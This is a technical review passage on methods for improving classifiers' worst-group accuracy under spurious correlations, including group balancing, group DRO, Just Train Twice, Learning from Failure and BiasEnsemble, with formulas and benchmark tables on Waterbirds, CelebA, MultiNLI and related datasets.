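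Cutting all groups to the size of the smallest can improve a classifier's accuracy on its worst group, even though it leaves less training data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains this for max-margin classifiers when extreme examples are fairly common. Extreme examples determine the decision boundary, and a larger group contains more of them, so equalizing the group sizes makes the boundary fairer to the small groups.

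### Class balancing over long training

For the class-balancing results, the researchers used group labels to choose how long to train the networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) instead used standard settings and trained until the networks had almost completely fitted the data. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.31 to 1 on Waterbirds, 5.71 to 1 on CelebA and 7.85 to 1 on CivilComments. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class upweighting or oversampling collapsed as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing.

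They believe that the networks overfit the rare group within the smaller class. On CelebA, each of the 1,387 blond men counts 5.71 times as much as a person with dark hair. This pushes the network harder to fit those men's photographs without giving it any new photographs of blond men to learn from. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. That would explain how Idrissi and colleagues reached 82.9% on CelebA with class oversampling, since their best run stopped after about 19 of 60 epochs.

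Subsampling by class avoids the repetition but can remove rare examples. On Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the only very small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It was the best method there, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

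LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture, discarding part of the larger class and oversampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. On Waterbirds, the best mixture first reduced the class ratio to 2:1 and reached 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for oversampling alone. On CivilComments, a 3:1 mixture reached 77.6%. This was measured over four groups that merge all eight identities into one attribute, so it can hide a failure on a single identity.

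Even with balanced classes, the network's features almost always varied more in a class's rarer group than in its common one, measured along each group's direction of greatest variation. A few dozen examples represent such a varied group poorly, and giving them extra weight doesn't make them more representative.

### Shifts within a group

Group DRO has a similar weakness, because it treats the 56 training images of waterbirds on land as representative of all such images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, re-split standard benchmarks so that the rare group looked different in the training and test data. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed under this change and that theirs still performed well.

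Their method replaces each group's loss with the loss after the worst small change to its examples' features:

$$L_g^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\; \max_{\|z - z_i\| \,\le\, \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z, y_i)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the list of features that enters the network's final layer. The features of a waterbird on land can move 7.9 times as far as those of a landbird on land, because its group is 62 times smaller. With two classes and a linear final layer with weights *v*, the worst change lowers the margin by ‖*v*‖ε/√*n<sub>g</sub>*. This reduction grows with the size of *v*, so unlike the effect of a fixed example weight, it doesn't become negligible over long training.

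The amount of protection, ε, is one more setting to tune. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn such settings from validation data instead of training a new network for each candidate value. An inner problem fits the final layer to the training data, and an outer problem adjusts the settings and the network's features to reduce the worst group's validation loss. One of the learned settings, η, controls how far the group weights can move from equality. As long as no weight reaches zero, the weights are

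$$q_g = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{L_g - \bar{L}}{\eta}$$

where *L̄* is the mean of the group losses. With four groups whose losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, η = 2 gives weights of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.45. A very large η gives equal weights, and η = 0 gives group DRO, so the validation data determines where to stand between the two.

Shen and colleagues prove that this can generalise about as well as an exhaustive search over settings, and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy when both the group shares and the rare groups themselves change. The validation set still needs group labels, and it can be small. Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, and CelebA has 182 of blond men, so the settings and features may end up fitted to a few unusual photographs.

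### Whether equal shares are best

All the balancing methods aim at equal group shares. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) tested whether other shares could do as well. In its model, a core feature follows a bell curve around a value set by the label, and a spurious feature follows one around a value set by the attribute. For each of 117,649 combinations of group shares, Pan, Wang and colleagues computed the best linear classifier and its mean accuracy over the four groups. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all combinations gave at least 91.8%.

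In this model, unequal group shares don't reduce accuracy if the attribute doesn't predict the label. Suppose both classes are equally common and 90% of each appears on land. Two groups are then nine times larger than the others, but the background carries no information about the bird, so the best classifier ignores it and is as accurate as with equal shares. This calculation assumes unlimited data, however, and a real network trained on few images of birds on water may still classify them poorly.

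Pan and colleagues derive how newly collected data should change each group's share of the training set to raise mean accuracy fastest. The best change often differs from moving straight towards balance. In their experiments on images and text, some unbalanced training sets did as well as or better than balanced ones.

### How much correct group labels buy

Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison tuned the penalty and the stopping time for every method, again with group-labelled validation data:

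| Dataset | Average: standard | Average: equal weights | Average: group DRO | Worst group: standard | Worst group: equal weights | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO thus gained 28, 41 and 11 points on the worst group and lost 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points of average accuracy. Its gains over the better-tuned standard networks of Idrissi and colleagues were only 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA, 10.4 on MultiNLI and 8.6 on CivilComments. Tuning a standard network with group labels on the validation set alone can therefore achieve much of the larger gain on Waterbirds and CelebA. The second premise holds in this favourable case, but only if the training procedure keeps the network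 from memorising the upweighted examples. A method that infers the groups would need a worst-group accuracy of about 87% to 91% on Waterbirds and 83% to 89% on CelebA to match one that is given them.

Whether the loss in average accuracy is worth it depends on how common the rare groups are where the network is used. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' standard network correctly classified about 98.6% of images in the common groups and 73% in the rare ones. If a group DRO network correctly classifies 93.5% of images in every group, the standard network has higher average accuracy until rare-group images make up about a fifth of the data it is used on, four times their share of the training set.

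## Using a model's mistakes to find the rare groups

Balancing the groups can raise worst-group accuracy when every training example has a correct group label. Without group labels, engineers have to guess which examples belong to rare groups. The third premise of the argument for amplifying bias is that the examples a biased model gets wrong are likely to be the rare ones. Engineers can collect these examples without knowing which attribute the model relies on.

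But a model also misclassifies some common examples, such as those with blurred birds or wrong labels, and it classifies rare examples correctly once it has memorised them. The premise holds less well the more often either happens.

### Weak models in language processing

Researchers in language processing began with shortcuts they already knew about. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) built a bias-only model, which predicts using only the shortcut. For the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, this was a simple classifier whose only input was how much the words of the two sentences overlapped. Pairs that share many words are often entailments, meaning the second sentence follows from the first.

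They then trained a main model while discounting whatever the bias-only model could already solve. One way is to multiply each example's loss by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. If *b* is 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.1, and if *b* is 0.1, it gets a weight of 0.9. Another way is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label *k* during training:

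$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

Only the main model learns, and it is used alone after training. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the normalized product is also 0.9, and the gradient on the main model's score for that label has size 0.1. If the bias-only model gives it 0.1, the gradient has size 0.9. In ordinary training, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

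Clark and colleagues tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, so word overlap does not help predict the answer. The pretrained language model BERT scored 62.4% after standard training, 69.2% with reweighting and 67.9% with the product of experts. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about one point.

Reweighting did worse when the shortcut only ruled out one of three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the product of experts. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias. They also warn that discounting examples the bias-only model already solves effectively shrinks the training set.

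Later methods did not require anyone to know the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a copy of BERT for three epochs on only 2,000 random MultiNLI pairs. They then collected its predictions on the remaining pairs, which it had never seen and so could not have memorised. Using these predictions in the product of experts, the main model scored 68.5% on HANS, about the same as with Clark and colleagues' hand-built model, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%.

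These shallow models separated the pairs only partly. Over ten runs, they classified 79–85% of pairs correctly where word overlap gave the right answer, and 56–59% where it did not. They made mistakes two to three times as often on the pairs that contradict the shortcut. The separation was much sharper for an artificial shortcut, a digit that usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on test pairs with a matching digit and close to 0% on pairs with a misleading one.

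*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) limited the first model's size instead of its data. It used a version of BERT with 4 million parameters to train one with 110 million. Of the small model's 1,000 most confident mistakes on MultiNLI, 43% were pairs with a negation word that it wrongly classified as contradictions, and another 43% were pairs with high word overlap that it wrongly classified as entailments. Researchers already knew about both shortcuts, but the method didn't use that knowledge. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, the larger model's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while on the other pairs it fell from 98.1% to 81.1%.

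The first model can also be too accurate. When Sanh and colleagues enlarged it to 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the misleading HANS pairs right but only 3% of the other HANS pairs. It scored 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger first model got most training pairs right, so the few it got wrong dominated the main model's training, and the main model apparently learned to predict the opposite of what the shortcut suggests.

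### The Just Train Twice algorithm

Liu and colleagues reduced the idea to two rounds of standard training:

1. Train a first model on all the training data for *T* epochs.
2. Collect this model's mistakes on the training data as the error set *E*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in *E* λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the new set.

The final model therefore minimises

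$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The table shows the settings they chose with group-labelled validation data, and the results.

| Dataset | *T* | λ | Average accuracy | Worst group: standard | Worst group: *Just Train Twice* | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 93.3% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 88.0% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
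| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 78.6% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 91.1% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, *Just Train Twice* closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. It also beat Learning from Failure, an earlier method with a deliberately biased first model, on all four datasets. But it lowered average accuracy, with the largest drop, 7.6 points, on CelebA. Its gains look smaller next to the standard networks that Idrissi and colleagues tuned more thoroughly. Those networks came within 1.5 points of it on Waterbirds and CelebA, and trailed it by five points on MultiNLI and eight on CivilComments.

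A related method, CVaR DRO, keeps choosing the examples with the highest loss throughout training instead of fixing a set in advance. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 75.9%. The chosen examples changed constantly, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of them. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they frequently updated their error set from the final model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 72.1% with one every 20, but it did not fall with one every 50, when it was 88.6%.

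### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well an error set picks out rare examples. Precision is the share of the error set that is rare, and recall is the share of rare examples that the error set contains. Let *r* be the rare share of the training data, *e<sub>r</sub>* the first model's error rate on rare examples and *e<sub>c</sub>* its error rate on common ones. Recall is simply *e<sub>r</sub>*, and Bayes' rule gives the precision:

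$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\, e_r}{r\, e_r + (1-r)\, e_c}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are rare. If the first model gets 80% of the rare examples and 4% of the common ones wrong, it makes 40 + 38 = 78 mistakes, and 51% of them are rare. Counting each mistake 20 times gives the rare examples a total weight of 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 out of 2,482, or about 33%. The table compares this with other hypothetical first models.

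| First model | Error rate, rare | Error rate, common | Mistakes | Precision | Rare share of weight, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 50% | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Partly biased | 80% | 4% | 78 | 51% | 33% |
| More biased | 95% | 2% | about 67 | 71% | 42% |
| Nearly everything memorised | 4% | 0% | 2 | 100% | 8% |

Dividing precision by its complement shows which error rate matters more:

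$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{e_r}{e_c}$$

If 5% of examples are rare, the first model must make mistakes 19 times as often on rare examples as on common ones for half of its mistakes to be on rare examples. Going from the partly biased model to the more biased one multiplies the odds that a mistake is on a rare example by about 2.4. A factor of 2 comes from halving the errors on common examples, and a factor of only 1.19 comes from the extra errors on rare ones.

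Precision also limits what upweighting can do. To give rare examples half the total weight, each of the partly biased model's mistakes would have to count 451 times, but each of the more biased model's mistakes only 33 times. At a factor of 451, the 78 mistakes would make up 97% of the training weight, and the final model could easily memorise them. This is a reason to amplify the first model's bias.

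*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) proves a "minority enrichment" theorem that is a special case of the same formula. The theorem assumes that the first model's answer matches the spurious attribute except in a small share ε of cases. The model then misclassifies a share 1 − ε of the rare examples and a share ε of the common ones. With 5% rare examples and ε = 0.02, as the paper supposes for Waterbirds, the precision is 72%. If ε is zero, every mistake is a rare example.

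Garg and colleagues' own measurements show a less clean separation of rare and common images. Their method sends each class's misclassified images to a "hard" branch of a tree-shaped network. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land, while the easy branches kept 92% of landbirds on land and 90% of waterbirds on water. If the training images divide at these rates, rare images could make up as little as a third of the hard branches, because even a small share of the common images is a large number. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that class imbalance can make a hard branch consist mostly of common examples. Their network still reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%.

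### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues used the training set's group labels to measure precision and recall for the single worst group in each dataset.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
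| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Recall is high, but most of each error set comes from other groups. For Waterbirds, the published figures imply the approximate contents of the whole set, and from these follows each group's share of the final model's training weight at λ = 100:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
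|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

Rare images make up about 46% of these 257 mistakes, not 72%. The first model got only 49% of the rare images wrong, compared with 98% in Garg and colleagues' example. More than half of its mistakes were waterbirds on water, which fit the pattern but belong to the smaller class.

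The new weights nonetheless remove most of the spurious correlation. Before reweighting, waterbirds make up 85% of water scenes and 1.6% of land scenes. Afterwards they make up 68% and 56%, so the background is a poor predictor of the type of bird.

On CelebA the same calculation gives a different result. The error set contains about 14,000 photographs, of which roughly 76% show blond women, 13% men with other hair colours and 9% blond men. At λ = 50, the blond share of the training weight rises from 2% to about 29% among men and from 24% to about 88% among women. Blond men get much more weight, but gender still predicts hair colour about as well as it did. Here *Just Train Twice* mainly corrects for class size. Idrissi and colleagues reached 82.9% on CelebA by oversampling the smaller class, without a first model, compared with 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*.

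The pattern is even clearer on CivilComments. For every identity, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. The first model evidently classified almost every comment as non-toxic. Liu and colleagues note that just balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

On MultiNLI, the first model got about 30% of all training pairs wrong, so its error set was large, and the worst group made up only a slightly larger share of it than of the data as a whole. The method also closed the smallest share of the gap to group DRO on this dataset. The evidence for the third premise is therefore good on Waterbirds but weak on MultiNLI. On CelebA and CivilComments, the mistakes include the worst group largely because it belongs to the smaller class.

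### When to stop the first model

If the first model stops training too early, it has learned little, and its mistakes are close to random or reflect only the class sizes. If it trains for too long, it memorises the rare examples, so they disappear from its error set. In the hypothetical table, the untrained model's error set has a precision of 5%, while the error set of the model that has memorised nearly everything contains only 2 of the 50 rare examples.

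Liu and colleagues varied *T* from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. The first model could train that long without memorising everything because it had the same strong penalty on large parameters as the Waterbirds network in the group DRO experiments. For the two text datasets, the search over settings led to a simpler optimiser for the first model than for the final one. The best *T* also depends on the size of the dataset. Sixty epochs on Waterbirds amount to about 288,000 image presentations and one epoch on CelebA to about 163,000, so the two settings are closer than their epoch counts suggest.

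LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a lower limit on the stopping time from their analysis of networks that learn the XOR rule. It is the length of the opening phase, in which the spurious weights outgrow all the others. Before the end of that phase, the mistakes may have little to do with the rare group. The phase lasts for a number of steps roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\log \log d}{\eta}$$

where *d* is the number of inputs and η the learning rate. This grows very slowly: going from 100 inputs to 10,000 lengthens it by about 45%. The result gives only the order of magnitude for an idealised network, so it can't tell an engineer which epoch to choose for a ResNet-50.

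Their simplified calculation for a single neuron suggests an upper limit as well. Once the spurious weight has settled, the core weight overtakes it after a training time (steps times learning rate) of

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{R(\lambda)}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^*}}{w_0}$$

Here λ is the share of examples that are rare, *R*(λ) is the core weight's growth rate, *w*<sub>0</sub> is its starting size, and γ* is the margin at which the spurious weight stops growing. In this model, the rarer the group, the longer its examples stay in the error set. With *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01, they stay for about 13 units of time if 10% of the examples are rare and about 59 if 1% are. But a network that trains repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds may memorise them long before it learns the core feature.

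Utama and colleagues' approach of collecting mistakes on data that the first model has not seen avoids memorisation, though the first model can still learn too little or too much. Li and colleagues replace mistakes with distances. They average a trained network's features within each class and treat an example as rare if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. In their model of the data, the core feature has size 1 and always matches the label, and the spurious feature has size *B* and matches it in a share ρ of examples. The split is then exactly right if

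$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

At ρ = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only about 5% larger than the core feature, but at ρ = 0.6 it has to be more than twice as large. The model includes no blurred or unusual birds. Assigning examples to the nearest average is itself a simple way to classify them, so on real photographs this method also relies on a classifier's mistakes.

### Whether the error set has to consist of rare examples

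The Waterbirds error set raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points, even though less than half of its images came from rare groups. The gain depended on how many images came from each group, not on how hard the individual images were. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

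Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to upweight only the bias-conflicting examples. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below *Just Train Twice*. They point out that this method ignores class imbalance. On Waterbirds, if each rare image counted 19 times, the background would no longer help predict the type of bird, but landbirds would still have 3.3 times the total weight of waterbirds. On CelebA, the method also upweights women with dark hair, who are the largest group.

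The common images in the error set can also be useful. When the waterbirds on water were removed from the set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 80.7%. This doesn't prove that those images are necessary, since the best λ may change without them. If λ stays at 100 after they are removed, waterbirds make up 13% of the weight in water scenes and 56% in land scenes, so water becomes associated with landbirds and land with waterbirds. Liu and colleagues caution that, in a similar test, they had tuned λ for the full error set.

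Higher precision is therefore not always better. A first model that relied more on the background would misclassify more landbirds on water, adding them to the error set, but it would also classify more waterbirds on water correctly, removing them from the set. The final model would then need a smaller λ and some other correction for the shortage of waterbirds.

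## Making the first model more biased with loss functions, filtering and synthetic images

On Waterbirds, the first model in *Just Train Twice* misclassified only about half of the rare images, and most of its mistakes were on common images. The fourth premise is that a more biased first model would pick out the rare images better. Researchers have tried to build one by changing the loss function, removing bias-conflicting examples from the training data, and training on synthetic images. The ideal first model would classify every image by the spurious attribute alone, without learning anything about the core feature or memorising exceptions.

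### A loss that favours easy examples

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, began by testing when a correlation does harm. In their Colored MNIST dataset, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually has its own type of corruption. When 99% of the Colored MNIST training images fitted the pattern, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which all combinations of digit and colour were equally common, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so it was not relying on the digit. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation cut accuracy on objects from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy on corruptions only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

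In the harmful cases, the loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only when the loss on aligned images was close to zero. The two kinds of image are therefore easiest to tell apart early in training, and Nam and colleagues wanted a first model that stays in that early state. They used generalised cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers had designed for data with wrong labels:

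$$\ell_q(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log *p*. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\ell_q}{dp} = -p^{\,q-1} = p^q \cdot \left(-\frac{1}{p}\right) = p^q \cdot \frac{d(-\log p)}{dp}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for every parameter is the ordinary gradient times *p<sup>q</sup>*. With *q* = 0.7, an example at *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one at *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%.

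Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the model's output has size 1 − *p*, so the hard example at *p* = 0.1 has nine times as much influence as the easy one at *p* = 0.9. Under the new loss, it has only about twice as much.

This moves the balance point at which the bias stops growing, which was a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ) for ordinary cross-entropy and a share λ of rare examples. In a two-class model that uses only the spurious attribute, setting the two groups' new gradients equal gives

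$$\gamma^*_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\,\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

If 5% of the examples are rare and *q* = 0.7, the balance point moves from a margin of 2.9 to 9.8. The rare examples also contribute much less to learning the core feature. The model almost stops learning from them, much as it would with wrong labels.

### The relative-difficulty weight

*Learning from Failure* trains the first and final models side by side, without a separate error set. On each mini-batch, the first model takes a step on the generalised loss, and the final model takes a step on ordinary cross-entropy with each example weighted by

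$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{first}}(x) + \ell_{\text{final}}(x)}$$

Both losses in this formula are ordinary cross-entropy. An example gets a weight near 1 if only the first model has a high loss on it, near 0 if only the final model does, and 0.5 if the two losses are equal.

Suppose most zeros in a dataset are red. Early in training, the first model gives a red zero's correct label a probability of 0.99, and the final model gives it 0.6. The losses are 0.01 and 0.51, so the red zero's weight is 0.02. For a green zero, the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, and the final model gives it 0.4. The losses are 3.00 and 0.92, so the green zero's weight is 0.77. The table also shows what would happen to the green zero with a worse first model.

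| Image | First model's *p* | Final model's *p* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Green zero, strongly biased first model | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Green zero, first model has partly learned digits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Green zero, first model has memorised it | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

If 1% of the images conflict with the pattern and all have the same numbers as the green zero, they get 29% of the total weight with the strongly biased first model and 18% with the partly biased one. Memorisation is worse, because it makes the conflicting images count for less than ordinary ones.

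Nam and colleagues compared standard training, their method and group DRO on test images with all combinations equally common:

| Aligned share of training data | Digits: standard | Digits: *Learning from Failure* | Digits: group DRO | Objects: standard | Objects: *Learning from Failure* | Objects: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
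| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

On CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute, accuracy on bias-conflicting photographs rose from 52.5% to 81.2% for hair colour but only from 33.8% to 45.5% for heavy make-up.

To test the special loss, they replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy in the first model and changed nothing else. At 99% aligned data, this removed nearly all of the benefit. Accuracy was 49.9% on digits, about the same as with standard training, and 25.2% on objects. With the special loss, the first model classified conflicting digits at close to chance, whereas an ordinary network got about half right.

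This comparison is direct, but it probably exaggerates the importance of extra bias. With the same loss, the first and final models are nearly identical networks, so their losses on each image are similar and every weight stays near 0.5. The method then cannot start separating the images. *Just Train Twice* instead compares the first model's predictions with the true labels, so it can benefit from a first model with only ordinary bias.

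The weights can also overcorrect. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) reports results for *Learning from Failure* on SbP, a medical image dataset. When 99% of the training data was aligned, the method raised accuracy on conflicting images from 4.9% to 64.4% but lowered accuracy on aligned images from 99.0% to 77.5%. With 95% aligned data, the final model did better on conflicting images (86.4%) than on aligned ones (69.6%).

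The method can also help when the training set contains no rare group. For their Biased Action Recognition dataset (BAR), Nam and colleagues put six typical pairs of action and place in the training set, such as climbing on a rock wall and diving underwater, and kept the atypical images for testing. The method raised test accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. Since there were no atypical pairs to upweight in training, it must have gained from giving more weight to harder images within the typical pairs.

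### Removing the exceptions before training

The special loss reduces the influence of conflicting examples but leaves them in the training data. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) asked whether a first model trained this way is as biased as it could be. They compared it with a first model trained on true labels for the spurious attribute, such as the colour of a digit or the gender of a face. These labels are normally missing, but the comparison shows what a fully biased first model can do.

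The comparison used Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the label is young or old and the spurious attribute is gender. In both, 1% of the training images were conflicting. On both datasets, the first model with the special loss did better than the fully biased model on test data without the correlation, which means it had learned something about digits or age. It therefore gave conflicting images lower weights, with a smaller gap between them and the weights of aligned images. The final model trained with these weights was also less accurate.

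Their method, BiasEnsemble, tries to get closer to the fully biased model without attribute labels:

1. Train five models from different random starting points with the special loss, for 1,000 steps each.
2. Let each model vote that an image is aligned if it gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.99.
3. Discard every image that gets fewer than three votes.
4. Train the first model on the remaining images with ordinary cross-entropy.
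5. Train the final model on all the images at the same time, using the relative-difficulty weight.

The voting stage adds little computation because the main training lasts 50,000 steps. Using several models helps because an attribute such as gender consists of many visual cues. Heat maps showed that one model relied mainly on lips and another on hairstyle.

The table gives accuracy on test data without the correlation. In Dogs & Cats, the spurious attribute is the animal's colour. This version of BAR has some atypical images in its training set.

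| Dataset | Conflicting share | Standard | *Learning from Failure* | With BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.8% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 51.1% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.7% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.8% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 55.6% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 61.0% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| BFFHQ | 2% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 80.3% |
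| BFFHQ | 5% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Dogs & Cats | 1% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Dogs & Cats | 5% | 69.9% | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| BAR | 1% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| BAR | 5% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The filter improved accuracy in every row, and it improved a second reweighting method by up to 15 points on Dogs & Cats. Lee and colleagues averaged the best test accuracy from each of five runs, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. The results stayed above those of *Learning from Failure* alone when the threshold was changed from 0.99 to other values between 0.9 and 0.999.

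With 1% conflicting images, the filter left the following:

| Dataset | Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Conflicting share of discarded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.4% | about 96% |
| BFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | about 9% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | about 7% |
| BAR | 98.4% | 51.4% | about 23% |

The last column follows from the other two. On BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, more than nine in ten of the discarded images were aligned. In *Just Train Twice*, a list with so many common images would waste most of the extra weight on them. Discarding aligned images does much less harm here, because the first model still has plenty of them to train on. High recall therefore matters more than high precision when filtering the first model's data.

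A single voting model also improved accuracy, but less reliably. On Dogs & Cats, its accuracy was 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across runs, compared with 81.5% and 1.1 points for five voting models. Using five biased models without discarding any images worked less well than filtering, because each model gradually learned the core feature from the conflicting images.

### Training the first model on synthetic images

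A filter misses some exceptions, and the first model can memorise those. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the first model only on synthetic images. These come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step and is trained to produce pictures of a given class. If nearly all the waterbirds in its training data are on water, it will mostly generate waterbirds on water.

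At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise in the current picture *x<sub>t</sub>* and removes part of it. Guidance strengthens the influence of the class label *y*:

$$\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The first term is the noise estimate given the class, the second is the estimate without the class, and *w* is the guidance strength. The researchers generated 1,000 images per class and asked people to check whether each one fitted the usual pattern. The share that did was 98.35% for Waterbirds (95% in the real training set), 99.7% for BFFHQ (99.5% in the real set) and 99.2% for BAR.

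They then used the first model in two ways. Recipe I has two stages, like *Just Train Twice*. The first model classifies the real training images, and an image counts as conflicting if the first model gets it wrong with an unusually high loss:

$$\ell_{\text{first}}(x) > \mu + \gamma\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that loss over the training set and γ is a setting. Group DRO then trains the final model on groups formed from the labels and these guesses. Recipe II is *Learning from Failure* with its first model replaced by the one trained on synthetic images, which stays frozen and only supplies losses for the weights.

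The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, accuracy on the conflicting images in BFFHQ, and average accuracy on BAR, whose test images are all atypical. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a standard network had misclassified.

| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 60.1% | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | – |
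| *Just Train Twice* | 83.8% | 62.2% | 68.5% | – |
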